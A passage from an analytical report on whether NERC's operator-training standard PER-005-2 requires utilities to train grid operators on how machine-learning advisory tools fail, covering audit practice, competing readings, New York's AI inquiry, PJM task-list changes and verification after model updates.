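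Sampling can miss operators who were not trained. Suppose a company has 40 operators, two of whom missed their overload training, and the auditor picks eight at random. The chance that the sample includes neither of the two is (32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 64%. The draft does not set a sample size. A fault in the lesson would be easier to find, because every operator receives the same materials.

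Auditors are also supposed to check a requirement more thoroughly when failure to comply with it would pose a greater risk to the grid. They may review every operator's training records, or they may leave the requirement out of the audit altogether. A company that has passed an audit should therefore find out whether the auditor looked at R1 before taking the result as approval of its training.

NERC also told auditors to judge whether the program as a whole assesses training needs, conducts the training and evaluates its effectiveness, and not to hold a company to any specific model, such as ADDIE. This protects a small utility that never sent out a questionnaire, and it is consistent with the Department of Energy's handbook, which presents its process as one of several that could work. But these three principles are so broad that a company could skip the step-by-step task analysis and still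 satisfy them if it had assessed its needs in some other way.

The biggest gap is in how auditors check the task list. They compare it with the company's own method, but the draft gives them no criteria for judging whether that method is good. If the method doesn't require identifying the software operators rely on, the company can follow it and still produce a list that leaves out the alarm assistant. The draft includes no instruction to ask about software, although an auditor who knows the control room might notice the omission, and NERC reserves the right to request evidence beyond the worksheet's examples.

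The evidence for the yearly evaluation can also be weak. NERC's measures list trainee feedback, supervisor feedback, course evaluations and learning assessments as examples of acceptable evidence. Feedback forms can show that operators found a class useful, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone can relieve an overload in 30 minutes. A trainee who has never seen the alarm assistant fail is also unlikely to complain that the class didn't cover its failures.

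### What the text never mentions

PER-005-2 does not mention software, advisory tools, automation or how a tool can fail. The only technologies in its requirements are the simulators and similar training technology in R4, and the protection systems that help determine which companies R4 covers.

The standard names hardly any training subjects, so this omission is not very significant. It does not mention alarms, voltage, contingency analysis or load shedding either, though operators need training in all of them. The only subject its requirements name for System Operators is emergency operations, in R4. The guidelines link to a list of recognised training topics in the manual for NERC's operator certification program, but that list is outside the standard and the link does not make it binding. Whether an operator must learn how an alarm assistant fails therefore depends on the employer's task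 list and on how much the words "systematic approach" require.

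## Does the standard require training on how advisory tools fail? The main views

It is debatable whether the standard requires a utility that installs an alarm assistant to teach operators how the assistant can fail, and whether a training rule is the right way to deal with the problem.

| View | Where it comes from | What a utility with a new alarm assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The duty already exists | A reading of the text | Work out what operators must know about the assistant's failures, and teach it |
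| The employer decides | A reading of the text | Follow its own analysis, which may call for very little |
| Guidance is enough while tools change | NERC's approach so far comes closest | Consider the training topics NERC recommends |
| The duty must be explicit | An argument from NERC's other training rules | Teach named subjects, or provide a minimum amount of practice |
| Design matters more than training | An argument from how control-room software has failed before | Choose a tool that exposes its own errors |

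Some of these views are compatible. Someone can believe that PER-005 requires training on how advisory tools fail and also that the requirement is too weak to rely on. The text and history of NERC's standards mostly support both views.

### The duty already exists

R1 of NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* requires a systematic approach to training. According to the guidelines attached to the standard, any such approach will identify the skills and knowledge needed for each listed task.

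Suppose a company lists "return an overloaded line to within its limit" as a task, and its operators now consult the alarm assistant first when a line trips. The meter on the overloaded line has frozen at 380 megawatts, so the assistant reports that the line is 20 megawatts under its limit when it is actually carrying 440. An operator who doesn't know that the assistant repeats meter readings without checking them may do nothing, and so fail at a listed task. On this reading, R1 required the company to identify that knowledge and teach it.

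The argument works as long as the task list includes the overload, even if it doesn't mention the assistant, because the analysis identifies what a person needs to know to do the task the way people in that control room actually do it.

A training manager who left out frozen meters because PER-005-2 doesn't name them would have a hard time calling the training program systematic. It is hard to see why the failures of machine-learning tools used by the same operators should be exempt.

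Utilities usually buy a machine-learning assistant because it changes how operators work. This weakens the argument, which a utility might make, that the assistant is only an aid and the task is the same as before. ERCOT, for example, expects machine-learning decision support to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions in critical moments. A list of reliability-related tasks should cover those moments.

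In its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the Department of Energy, NERC suggested that artificial intelligence would let less experienced operators perform the tasks of more senior ones, and offered this as a remedy for a shortage of skilled staff. This strengthens the case for training, because a junior operator who could not have done the task alone cannot compare a strange recommendation with what they would have done, as a senior operator can. The tool hides the junior operator's lack of skill without correcting it, and FERC confirmed in Order 742 that training must address the gap between the skills a task requires and those each operator has.

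The nearest thing to an official precedent is an older rule about one kind of automation, the protection systems that detect a fault and automatically disconnect equipment. The standard PRC-001 required Transmission Operators, Balancing Authorities and generating companies to be familiar with the "purpose and limitations" of the protection systems in their areas. When it prepared to retire that rule, NERC (2016) told Transmission Operators that its personnel and training standards already covered part of the duty. One of those standards, PER-005-2, did not mention the limitations of protection systems as a training subject.

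This precedent helps only to a limited extent. The drafters claimed that the training standards covered part of the old duty, and they dealt with the rest by requiring control rooms to consider the functions and limitations of protection systems when assessing the grid. Protection systems also differ from alarm assistants because they act on the grid directly and because operators had an express duty to understand them for years before anyone relied on an implied one.

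Even if this interpretation is right, the standard would require companies to find out what operators need to know without specifying what to teach them. One company might conclude that its operators should rehearse an overload while the assistant shows a false flow. Another might add a slide to an existing class warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Both could claim to have identified the necessary knowledge and taught it. An auditor would struggle to disprove the second company's claim without evidence that its operators still accept false readings.

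### The employer decides

The opposite reading is that the standard does not require this training, because each company writes its own task list and the guidelines about skills and knowledge are not binding. If NERC had wanted operators to study how particular tools fail, it could have required it, as it did with simulation technology in R4.

The history also supports this reading. When NERC removed the 32-hour minimum, it trusted employers to decide how much emergency training operators need. It would be odd if NERC had reserved a decision about one kind of software for itself without saying so.

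Because penalties can be heavy, fairness also requires that a company be able to work out in advance what the standard demands. R1 doesn't specify whether operators must learn that a forecast's 90% range can drift out of calibration, or only that forecasts are sometimes wrong.

Employers do know more than NERC about their own control rooms. Consider two utilities with the same assistant. The first has a written procedure that requires operators to treat the assistant's answer as a lead and confirm every overload on the ordinary displays before acting. Operators at the second act on the answer directly. A wrong answer would delay the first utility by perhaps a minute but could cause the second to lose a line. The same compulsory lesson would waste time at the first and might be too little at the second.

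These are good reasons to let a utility decide what training the assistant calls for, but much weaker reasons to let it skip that assessment. R1 lets a company choose its method, but the method must be systematic. The first utility in the example has a sound defence if it considered the assistant, found that its procedure limits the damage, and decided that a short lesson was enough. A utility that never considered the assistant does not have that defence, because it has no analysis to defer to.

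People who hold this view sometimes add that auditors are not allowed to dictate training content. That goes beyond NERC's draft instructions to auditors, which only ruled out insisting on a particular training model. An auditor who follows those instructions can still ask why the lesson on overloads leaves out the first screen that operators look at. If the company has a good answer, the auditor has little ground to demand a different lesson.

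Both readings leave the content of the lesson largely to the employer. They differ on a company that has no lesson and no reason for not having one, and in that case the duty-based reading is stronger.

### Guidance while the tools change

NERC's conduct fits the view that guidance is better than a rule, though it has not explicitly argued for that view. In the 2024 comments, NERC supported the industry's use of new technology, promised to identify and monitor the risks, and said it was working with companies on guidance for deploying these tools. The statement about guidance appears in a passage on cyber security and cites a 2022 security strategy, so it was not a plan for operator training.

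In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on artificial intelligence and machine learning in real-time operations. NERC drew on a survey that received 47 responses, recommended topics for operators' training, and took the position that operators should have the final input. The paper is advice, so an auditor cannot cite it as a requirement.

Forty-seven responses can reveal concerns that the industry shares, but not how common the tools are or how many companies already train operators for the tools' failures. NERC's registry held more than 1,800 organisations that year, although many of those have no transmission control room.

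Giving the operator final input protects the grid only if the operator has the time and knowledge to refuse a bad recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommends raising output by 160 megawatts at a plant on the wrong side of the bottleneck. An operator who approves the change has had the final input, but the line is now more overloaded than before. The condition is harder to meet if less experienced operators take over senior tasks, as NERC hopes they will.

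The best argument for guidance is speed. PER-005-2 took effect 41 months after NERC convened the informal group that drafted it, while CAISO's outage assistant went from pilot to production in about a year. If NERC had started work on a training rule during that pilot, in July 2025, and moved at the same pace, the rule would take effect in December 2028. By then, a requirement to teach operators that language models invent breaker names might cover a fault that developers had mostly fixed and omit newer ones.

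Guidance can also be slow to produce. CIGRÉ set up its working group on machine learning in control rooms in early 2022 and finished its brochure for grid-operation professionals in mid-2024, more than a year after its industry survey closed. A voluntary document doesn't need ballots or FERC's approval, but volunteers with other jobs often write it.

The argument from speed also applies to only some failures. Language models change from year to year, but meters still freeze, and forecasts still go wrong when demand rises above anything in their training data. A rule about those two failures would have made sense ten years ago and will probably make sense ten years from now.

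Voluntary advice also has the least effect on companies that bought an assistant to save money on experienced staff. A company that rewrites its training because of a white paper was probably taking the problem seriously already. The electricity industry knows this weakness from the 2003 blackout, when all of NERC's standards were voluntary, though the comparison is not exact because today's advice supplements a binding standard.

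Still, advice can gain some force through R1. NERC's recommended topics could serve a similar role to the Department of Energy's training handbook, which nobody has to follow. Once NERC has published topics that operators should learn about these tools, a company that considers none of them will find it harder to show that its analysis was systematic.

### New York asks for an inventory

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission took a step between advice and a training rule by opening an inquiry into how electricity, gas and water utilities use artificial intelligence. At that stage the commission had only asked for information. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, called the inquiry an audit, a word that may suggest the commission had already inspected utilities and found fault.

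According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will judge the procedures against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and specify whether each tool uses classical machine learning or a generative model.

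The commission's concerns, which include hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", overlap with the failures operators might meet. A forecast that breaks down outside familiar conditions would be an example of brittleness. The commission's definition of an AI system covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes ordinary forecasting tools as well as language models.

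Most of the uses that the utilities described have little to do with handling an overloaded line. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, mentioned customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid told reporters that it would supply the inventory and pointed to its existing policies for protecting customer data. None of the reported demands concerns what control-room staff must learn. Training could still come in through the frameworks. The one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, includes training staff to manage the risks of artificial intelligence.

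The inventory may matter more for PER-005-2 than the commission intended, because it could alert auditors to software that a task list leaves out. New York cannot enforce the standard, but a utility that has told its state regulator in writing that its control room uses an alarm assistant would struggle to convince a NERC auditor that it had overlooked the assistant.

### The duty must be explicit

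Those who want a clearer rule can accept the argument that the standard already requires this training and still object that it takes many steps to get from the words "systematic approach" to a lesson on how a tool fails. A company's lawyer can contest any of those steps, and the company that pays for the training also makes the initial decision about whether operators need the lesson.

The history of training on protection systems, which is the best precedent for the implied duty, supports this side even more. Dahlgren, in *PER-006 and You*, a guide from a company that provides services to power plants, recalls that many people found the old duty to be "familiar with" protection systems vague and could not tell which staff it covered or what content an auditor could measure and enforce. NERC's remedy for generating companies was a new standard, *Specific Training for Personnel* (PER-006-1),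 whose stated purpose is to train people on "specific topics essential to reliability". It requires training on protection systems for plant staff who control a generator in real time. FERC approved the new standard and the retirement of the old one in a single order, which the Federal Register published in 2018.

NERC replaced the old rule for being too vague, even though that rule contained the word "limitations". An implied duty to teach the limitations of advisory tools is vaguer still, because the word doesn't appear in the requirement. This is a serious problem for the view that R1 is good enough as it stands.

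A standard can also prescribe specific training content while using a systematic approach. NERC's standard for restoring the grid after a blackout, EOP-005, lists subjects that restoration training for System Operators must include. It also requires at least two hours of training every two years for field switching crews with unusual restoration duties. NERC has kept small fixed minimums where it thinks they matter, even though it had told FERC that a uniform minimum for emergency training was inconsistent with the systematic approach.

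A short rule could require every operator who uses an advisory tool in a listed task to complete two exercises a year, one in which the tool gives wrong advice and one in which it is unavailable. If each exercise takes an hour, a company with 40 such operators would need 80 operator-hours a year. An auditor could check the records in an afternoon. The rule would not name any product or type of model, so new software would not make it obsolete.

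It would, however, need a definition of "advisory tool", which is hard to write. New York's definition covers any machine that makes predictions toward objectives set by people, which arguably includes contingency analysis, a program that control rooms have used for decades. A definition limited to language models would exclude the load forecast that cannot go above 3,000 megawatts. A company could also spend a lot of time arguing about whether a feature that ranks alarms gives advice.

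Explicit wording can also leave out training on failures. When NERC wrote PER-006-1, it replaced "purpose and limitations" with "operational functionality". A plant operator can learn how a protection system functions without learning much about when it fails. If a future rule required training on the functionality of advisory tools, vendors' product demonstrations might satisfy it. Some of these would be worse than no training, because operators who see a tool only when it works learn to expect that it always will.

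NERC would probably also ask for evidence of harm, as it did before excluding the staff who maintain control-room software from PER-005-2. Few control rooms yet use a language model in real time, so a review of incidents today might find almost nothing. The review could also miss cases that did occur. For example, an incident report will record that an operator took 25 minutes to relieve an overload, but unless the investigator asks what was on the screen, it may not record that the assistant showed the wrong flow for the first ten minutes.

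The lack of incidents is a reason to keep an explicit rule modest, but not a good reason to omit it. Eighty hours a year is little time compared with the damage a cascading outage can do, if the exercises improve how operators respond.

### Better tools instead of better-trained users

If an assistant shows an incorrect power flow, the obvious response is to fix the software, because a fix reaches every operator at once and stays in place, while training has to reach operators on every shift and be remembered for years.

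The 2003 blackout is the best example. Early that afternoon the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning. For more than an hour operators did not know they had lost their alarms, and they took the quiet screens as a sign that little was wrong. Training might have made them more suspicious, but a monitor on the alarm system is more dependable, and NERC eventually required one. Its standard TOP-010 requires Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities to have a monitor that tells operators when the alarm processor has failed, and procedures for showing operators the quality of the real-time data they rely on.

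Similar protections would catch many of the failures of advisory tools:

- If the other meters at a substation imply a flow of 440 megawatts and the line's own meter shows 380, software can flag the 60-megawatt mismatch every time the screen refreshes.
- A load forecast can carry a warning whenever demand approaches the highest level in its training data.
- Next to its 90% range, a forecast can display how often demand has really fallen within the range over the past month.
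- An assistant can check every breaker it names against the company's database before the operator sees the instruction.

These checks suit a computer better than a person with 14 minutes to act. Control rooms already use a program called a state estimator to find readings that don't fit together, so the first check is not unusual. Some developers also have software do the checking, including NREL, whose eGridGPT uses a simulated grid.

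A check only covers failures that somebody thought of. Software can confirm that a breaker exists more easily than it can confirm that opening it is sensible when a third line is out for maintenance and another storm is on the way. Testing the action on a simulated grid helps, but if the simulation starts from the same frozen meter reading the tool used, the wrong action will pass. Explanations have a similar limit. They give a careful operator something to check, but a hurried one may simply find the advice more convincing.

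After a warning, the operator must still solve the problem. Suppose the screen shows that the assistant's data are unreliable and that 12 minutes remain. The operator must now confirm the overload from other readings and find 160 megawatts of redispatch without help. With better design, operators therefore need to know less about spotting errors, but more depends on their manual skill, the ability to diagnose and solve the problem without the tool. If a utility spent its whole budget on warnings, its operators would know when to stop trusting the assistant but would be unprepared to take over.

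PER-005-2 can't settle whether tool failures should be addressed through design or training, because it regulates employers' training and doesn't cover the software they buy. TOP-010 shows that NERC can also write rules about tools, so the choice is partly about which standard to amend. Better design seems more effective than training for frozen meters and overstretched forecasts, but the operator is still the last safeguard against advice that is plausible, passes every automatic check and is wrong.

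### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute over the existing duty depends on what counts as a change to a task. If installing an alarm assistant modifies the task of relieving an overload, R3 already requires the company to verify its operators again within six months, and an extra rule looks less necessary. If it doesn't, an operator the company verified in 2017 may never have to show that they can use the assistant safely.

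The check required by R3 may prove very little about whether an operator can cope when the machine-learning assistant fails. A supervisor can satisfy R3 by watching the operator relieve an overload while the assistant works perfectly, then signing the form. People who trust employers to decide on the training must assume that an operator who passes this check can also do the job when the assistant fails. Supporters of an explicit rule doubt this, and would have the standard specify the failure conditions for the check.

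Every proposal to teach operators how advisory tools fail assumes that the training will produce calibrated reliance, meaning that operators follow a tool's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Training that only makes operators suspicious could lead them to reject good advice along with bad, which would do the grid some harm. If experiments show that trained people accept false advice about as often as untrained people, the case for better tool design becomes much stronger, because a legal duty to train would mostly ensure attendance without making operators better at judging advice.

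The last uncertainty is whether occasional practice preserves manual skill. NERC's insistence on the operator's final input depends on that skill, as does any design that hands the problem back to a person when the data are faulty. An operator who relieves overloads with an assistant all year, except for an hour in a simulator, may still be able to find the 160 megawatts in time without it. If not, two exercises a year would be too few, and utilities would have to consider switching the assistant off during some real shifts.

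## When a new tool changes an operator's task

Under R3, a company that modifies or adds a task has six months to verify that each of its operators can perform it. A utility that installs a redispatch tool therefore has to decide whether it has modified a task. PER-005-2 does not define a modification, and the answer depends partly on how the company wrote its task list.

### From a job to a task list

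Under R1, the company may choose how it makes the list but must document the method. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Table-Top Job Analysis* (1994), another handbook for nuclear facilities, describes one quick method. Two to four people who do the job meet for about three days with a supervisor and sometimes one or two other experts. A facilitator runs the discussion but leaves technical decisions to the group.

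The group divides the job into broad duty areas, usually 8 to 12, and lists the tasks in each. A whole job normally has between 50 and 200 tasks. Members first list tasks from memory and then consult procedures, which helps them catch rare tasks. In the Department's example, the group forgets a critical task that comes up once every three years and finds it only when it checks the procedures.

A company can also take tasks straight from its procedures or adapt a similar employer's task list, an option the Department recommends considering first. Adapting a list saves time, but if the other employer has no redispatch tool, its list will describe how people work without one.

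The table-top method assumes that experienced workers can describe their job better than anyone else. The Department warns that a newly created job may have no experts yet. A control room in its first month with a new tool has a milder form of this problem. Its operators know how to relieve an overload, but they have rarely done it with the tool and may never have seen the tool fail.

The method's rules for wording tasks keep most software off the list. A task must have a clear beginning and end, and it must be observable and measurable. The statement needs a verb and an object and should normally be no more than eight words long, as in "return an overloaded line to within its limit." "Use the redispatch tool" doesn't qualify, because the tool is only a means of doing the work. In the Department's comparison, a mechanic's task is adjusting the carburetor, not using the screwdriver.

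Statements about knowledge don't belong on the list either. If someone proposes "the operator should know that meters can freeze", the facilitator asks what the operator does with that knowledge. The answer might be "confirm line flow from independent readings", which can go on the list because someone can observe it.

A task list may be sound even if it never mentions an alarm assistant, because trainers account for software only when they break each task into steps. An auditor checking whether a company has considered the assistant will learn more from that breakdown than from the list.

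### How much practice a rare task earns

Once the list is complete, the group decides how much training each task needs. The table-top method uses the same three categories as the Department's main handbook and adds a fourth, "pre-train", for tasks that come up only every few years and that the company can schedule. Someone who will do the work next month takes the class this month. Relieving an overload can't go in this category, however rare it becomes, because a storm can cause an overload without that much warning.

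It belongs under "overtrain", the group for tasks that have extreme consequences and that people perform too seldom to stay proficient. The Department gives the example of repeating the training every two years.

Suppose each operator used to relieve four serious overloads a year. The utility then installs a tool that supplies a good plan for seven out of eight of them, and operators come to rely on it. Each operator now has to work out a redispatch unaided only once every two years. The task is as important as before and easier to forget, so operators should practice it more.

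Labeling the task "overtrain" does not by itself replace the practice that operators have lost. An operator used to plan eight redispatches in two years. With the tool, an operator plans two in the same period, one on the job and one in an exercise. The company would have to hold seven exercises every two years to get back to eight, and whether operators need that many depends on how fast the skill fades.

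The main handbook, from the U.S. Department of Energy, could lead a company to rank the overload lower just as operators began to need more practice. In its questionnaire, workers rate each task from 1 to 5 for difficulty, importance and frequency. A task that comes up every three months scores 3 for frequency, and one that comes up less than once a year scores 1, so the overload's frequency score would drop from 3 to 1. The handbook then describes a scale with difficult, important and frequent tasks at one end and easy, less important and infrequent ones at the other. A company would move the overload down if it treated this scale as a ranking. A careful company can avoid this mistake because frequency normally counts for least and companies set their own cutoffs.

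The difficulty rating is a bigger problem. Operators who use the tool to relieve overloads may rate the task's difficulty 2, but they might rate it 5 with the tool switched off. If the questionnaire doesn't specify which situation to rate, the company may conclude that a hard task has become easy and cut training that operators would need if the tool failed. Asking for both ratings would solve this.

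In the table-top method, numerical ratings are a last resort for groups that can't agree, partly because they take longer and prompt less useful discussion. Even the nuclear industry has found them a burden, and its trade association, NEI, issued a bulletin to reduce the administrative work. Few utilities will want to repeat the exercise for every piece of new software, so they need a way to tell which changes matter.

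### The test for a modified task

A note to auditors in the 2014 draft worksheet comes closest to defining a modification. In it, NERC told auditors that a change is not a modification if it does not affect "the task performance or knowledge requirements", and gave rewording for clarity as the example. If a company changes "return an overloaded line to within its limit" to "bring an overloaded line back within its limit", it does not have to re-verify that its operators can perform the task.

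A task is modified when the work itself changes. The steps, the time allowed or the necessary knowledge can change completely while the wording in the company's task list stays the same. Rewording the list doesn't by itself modify any task.

A change in either performance or knowledge seems to be enough to count as a modification, since the exemption covers only changes that affect neither. But NERC did not say that every change outside the exemption is a modification, so people could still disagree about a change with a very small effect, such as a new colour for overloaded lines.

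Companies should check this wording against the final worksheet before relying on it. The wording is only guidance in either version, and R3 itself refers to "a modification or addition".

R3 also does not prohibit operators from performing a modified task before the company has verified that they can do it. If a utility changes its overload procedure on 1 March, an operator could follow the new procedure in real emergencies until the end of August without being verified.

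### How PJM handled two new procedures

PJM Interconnection, which maintains task lists for operators at its member companies, had to apply these rules in the summer of 2026. The changes involved new emergency procedures rather than new software, but PJM faced the same decision as a utility adopting a new tool.

The changes came from Revision 98 of Manual 13, PJM's emergency operations manual. The revision took effect on 24 June (PJM, 2026), and much of it corrected or renamed existing material. Two additions affected the task lists: a notice called a Capacity Advisory, and Attachment O, a procedure for using back-up generators in an emergency.

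PJM issues a Capacity Advisory up to five days ahead when it forecasts that available generation will be close to the amount it needs. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM may follow the advisory with actions such as recalling equipment from maintenance, warning neighbouring grids to expect less power from PJM, and asking members to update their information on generators.

Attachment O covers a more severe situation, in which PJM expects a shortage that could lead to load shedding. PJM then notifies the Department of Energy, which can issue an emergency order letting large users such as data centers run their back-up generators as a last resort. In a presentation to members, PJM (2026) sought to have the procedure in place before summer and predicted that rapid growth in large loads would make it more important.

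On 14 July PJM's manager of member training, Curley (2026), in *PJM Task List Impacts*, proposed these changes to the lists:

| Change to the task list | Who it affects | Who provides the training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity Advisory added to objective 5.1 | Generation dispatchers | PJM | None specified |
| Capacity Advisory added to objective 7.1 | Transmission Owners' operators | PJM | No reverification |
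| New task 7.4 for Attachment O | Transmission Owners' operators | Each member company | Due by 24 December 2026 |

Objectives 5.1 and 7.1 are enabling objectives, which cover the knowledge or skills behind a task. Curley did not reverify the Transmission Owners' operators because the Capacity Advisory would have a limited impact on them.

This test is looser than the one in NERC's draft. PJM planned to train operators on the advisory, which suggests that they had something new to learn, and a strict auditor could call that a change in knowledge requirements. PJM's decision still seems reasonable, because the advisory gives days of notice and an operator who misunderstands it has time to ask. Rechecking every operator on the whole task would take a lot of work for little benefit.

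The deadline for task 7.4 is exactly six months after the manual took effect, so PJM evidently counted from the start of the new procedure. Almost three weeks of that period had passed by the time of Curley's presentation. An earlier draft from PJM (2026) gave 23 July as the manual's effective date, which by the same count would have put the deadline at 23 January 2027.

Companies can opt out of task 7.4 if it doesn't apply to them, under PJM's Manual 40, which describes its members' systematic approach to training. PJM's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for July record that its operations staff had approved companies' opt-outs from tasks as part of a required annual review. A PJM member therefore needs PJM's agreement to leave out such a task, a safeguard that PER-005-2 does not include.

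A utility that installs an alarm assistant could follow PJM's example by adding the assistant to an enabling objective, holding a class and not verifying anyone again. But PJM's reason, that the impact was limited, would also have to apply to the assistant, and that is hard to argue if operators consult it first in every emergency. PJM's decision also does not bind NERC's auditors.

### One redispatch tool, used in three ways

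In the storm example, a line is 40 megawatts over its limit. The utility, which has 40 operators, might buy a tool that recommends which plants to use for the 160 megawatts of redispatch. The effect on the task list would depend on what the utility does with the recommendation.

| How the utility uses the tool | Task list | Training | Six-month clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays advice beside an unchanged procedure | Probably stays the same | Should cover the advice if operators use it | Disputed |
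| Starts the procedure with a review of the advice | Has a modified task, or a new one | Must cover how to judge the advice | Starts when the procedure changes |
| Lets the software act while the operator supervises | Loses the old task and gains a supervisory one | Must cover only the new task | Starts for the new task only |

#### Advice beside the old procedure

A utility might add a machine-learning panel to the operators' screen but leave the procedure unchanged, so that operators must still work out the redispatch themselves. Those who think the standard lets employers decide whether a task has changed would say that this one has not, so the deadline for verifying that operators can perform a new or modified task does not apply.

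That holds only while operators follow the procedure. If they used to take 12 minutes to make the first call to a power plant and now take three, they have probably stopped working out their own plan, so the way they perform the task has changed even though the procedure hasn't. HSI's *The Real Challenge with PER-005 Compliance* says auditors look for a training program that matches how operators work today. HSI sells help with updating these programs and cites no audits, but its claim is consistent with the draft worksheet's emphasis on performance.

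Training is easier to justify than reverification. The U.S. Department of Energy recommends updating a task analysis when either equipment or procedures change. If the duty to train already exists, it applies from the day the panel appears, and the utility must teach operators how the panel can fail.

It is unclear when the six months would start, because operators come to rely on a tool over weeks and nobody records the day they stopped doing the calculation themselves. The installation date is the only clear starting point, so a cautious utility would use it.

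Supporters of an explicit rule have their best example here, because a utility has an incentive to leave its procedure out of date. If it revises the procedure to match what operators do, it has to verify the capabilities of 40 people, whereas doing nothing lets it claim that the task hasn't changed. Those who prefer guidance would accept a good lesson without a deadline. Someone who puts design first might hide the tool's recommendation until the operator has entered a plan, which would preserve the old task but lose much of the time the tool saves.

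#### A procedure that starts with the advice

Suppose the utility issues a new procedure on 1 March 2027 that requires the operator to review the tool's recommendation, check the readings behind it, accept or reject it, and then test the result in contingency analysis.

This changes both the steps of the task and the knowledge it requires, so the utility has modified the task even if its wording on the list stays the same. The utility would have until 1 September to verify all 40 operators, or about three every two weeks. Someone who favors leaving such decisions to employers would have little basis to object. PJM's exception for limited impact would be a poor fit for the first step of an emergency procedure.

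The utility can still choose how to record the change. It could keep the task "return an overloaded line to within its limit" and verify everyone on the modified version. Or it could add a task, "evaluate a redispatch recommendation". This meets the table-top criteria because it involves more than using a tool and ends in an observable decision.

Adding a separate task could let the utility do less, because it might claim that only the new task needs verification and that the old one is unchanged. An operator could then show that they can judge a recommendation when the grid is quiet, while their only proof that they can relieve an overload dates from 2017. Verifying the whole modified task is safer, since the operator has to judge the advice and still get the line below 400 megawatts in time.

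The main disagreement would be about the content of the training and the check. Those who favour guidance might accept NERC's recommended topics, while supporters of an explicit rule would insist on an exercise in which the tool gives bad advice. The order of the steps also matters, because an operator who sees a confident recommendation before checking the meters may check them less carefully. Having the operator check the meters first would take perhaps a minute, which is less time than any training would take.

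#### Software that acts on its own

In the last version, the software sends new output targets to the plants, and the operator watches and can stop it. NERC would class this as active control rather than an advisory tool. The utility replaces "return an overloaded line to within its limit" on its task list with "supervise automatic redispatch".

The new statement is poor. The Department advises against vague verbs such as "check" and "coordinate", and "supervise" is also vague. The task also has no clear end, because the operator supervises all shift. "Stop automatic redispatch" would be better, since an assessor can watch someone do it.

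After the operator stops the software, the line is still overloaded and someone has to find the 160 megawatts. Unless the utility has arranged otherwise, that person is the operator. The utility has therefore deleted a task from its list that its operators may still have to perform, in difficult conditions.

PER-005-2 does little to prevent this. The six-month deadline applies when the utility adds the supervisory task but not when it deletes the old one, because R3 covers only modifications and additions. Once the old task is deleted, R1 no longer requires the utility to train operators to relieve an overload, so an operator hired the following year may never learn how. Simulator training under R4 might still include the task, but R4 doesn't specify which emergencies to rehearse.

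An auditor could easily miss the deletion of a task. In the draft worksheet, NERC asks companies whether they have modified or added a task and tells auditors to look for additions, partly by comparing the current task list with an earlier one. That comparison would reveal a missing task, but NERC does not tell auditors to ask about it.

Deleting the task looks even stranger given the ratings, because a task that stays on the list should get more practice as automation makes it rarer. Once the task is deleted, the utility no longer has to provide any practice, although the operator may need the skill as much as before.

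The utility can argue for deleting the task. According to the Department, a valid list contains only tasks that belong to the job, and training people for work they will never do wastes money. The utility can reasonably delete the task if a second, independent system takes over when the first fails and no procedure requires a person to step in.

Before deleting a task, the company should therefore search its emergency procedures for any step that requires an operator to perform it. If it finds one, the task is still part of the job and should stay on the list, with a note that operators perform it when the software is off. Those who think R1 already covers tool failures would say that a company that skips this search isn't being systematic. Supporters of an explicit rule would write the search into the standard, and might add outside approval like PJM's for opt-outs.

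The 2003 blackout task force, as quoted by FERC, wanted operators to learn to "recognize and respond to" abnormal automation. The task "Supervise automatic redispatch" covers recognizing it, but the utility deleted the task that covered responding to it.

Better design can reduce the danger but not remove it. The emergency rating allows 30 minutes, and the plants need 16 of those to change their output. Software that reports failure after two minutes leaves the operator 28 minutes to respond. If it runs for 15 minutes before reporting failure, even an operator who knows exactly what to do will run out of time.

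### A new model behind the same screen

Vendors retrain machine-learning models on new data, sometimes every few weeks. The screen and the procedure stay the same, so the operator's task appears unchanged. Whether retraining modifies the task depends on the part of the draft test that covers knowledge.

Suppose the first version of the redispatch tool recommends only conventional power plants, which can hold a new level of output for as long as they have fuel. The vendor then retrains it on a year of data that includes a large new battery. The tool now recommends 160 megawatts from the battery, which can sustain that output for only an hour. The flow on the line drops below its limit and contingency analysis shows no problem, but the overload returns an hour later. An operator now needs to ask how long each recommended source can sustain its output, so the update has changed the knowledge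 requirements and modified the task.

Most updates will do much less. If the new version picks slightly cheaper plants from the same group, operators don't need to learn anything.

Treating every update as a modification would be unworkable. With monthly updates, a utility with 40 operators would have to complete 480 verifications a year, and by the six-month deadline for one version it would have installed six newer ones. Exempting all updates is just as hard to defend, because a vendor could replace a model that ranks power plants with a language model that writes switching instructions and keep the same screen. Operators who had learned to look for frozen meters would then also have to check the instructions for breakers that don't exist.

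The draft test also rewards vague training. Suppose one utility teaches operators that a demand forecast is unreliable above 3,000 megawatts, the highest demand in the model's training data. When the vendor retrains the model on data up to 3,600 megawatts, that lesson is out of date and the utility has to correct it. Another utility has taught its operators only that forecasts can be wrong. It can claim that nothing they need to know has changed, even though they were less prepared than the first utility's operators.

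One solution is to teach checks that work for any version, such as confirming the flow with independent readings and asking how long the relief will last. Operators would then need a new lesson only when an update introduces a failure that those checks would miss. Supporters of an explicit rule propose a fixed number of exercises a year, which would also help because operators would regularly practise with the current version without anyone having to decide whether it counts as a modification.

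The utility still has to find out what each update does. It could run the old and new versions on the same 200 past overloads and have an experienced operator review every case where their advice differs. The kind of difference matters more than the number. Fifty cases where the new version chooses a different but similar plant may need only a notice to staff, while a single recommendation to rely on a battery could justify a new lesson and a new check. The utility can do this review only if it knows an update is coming, so it should require advance notice in the purchase contract.

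## What verifying an operator's capability shows

If a supervisor watches an operator relieve an overload, then signs and dates a form, the company has probably met R3 for that operator and task. It never has to repeat the check unless the task changes. Yet R3 is the only requirement in PER-005-2 that NERC assigned a High risk factor, and the only one that makes a company prove what each individual can do.

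### One check per person and task

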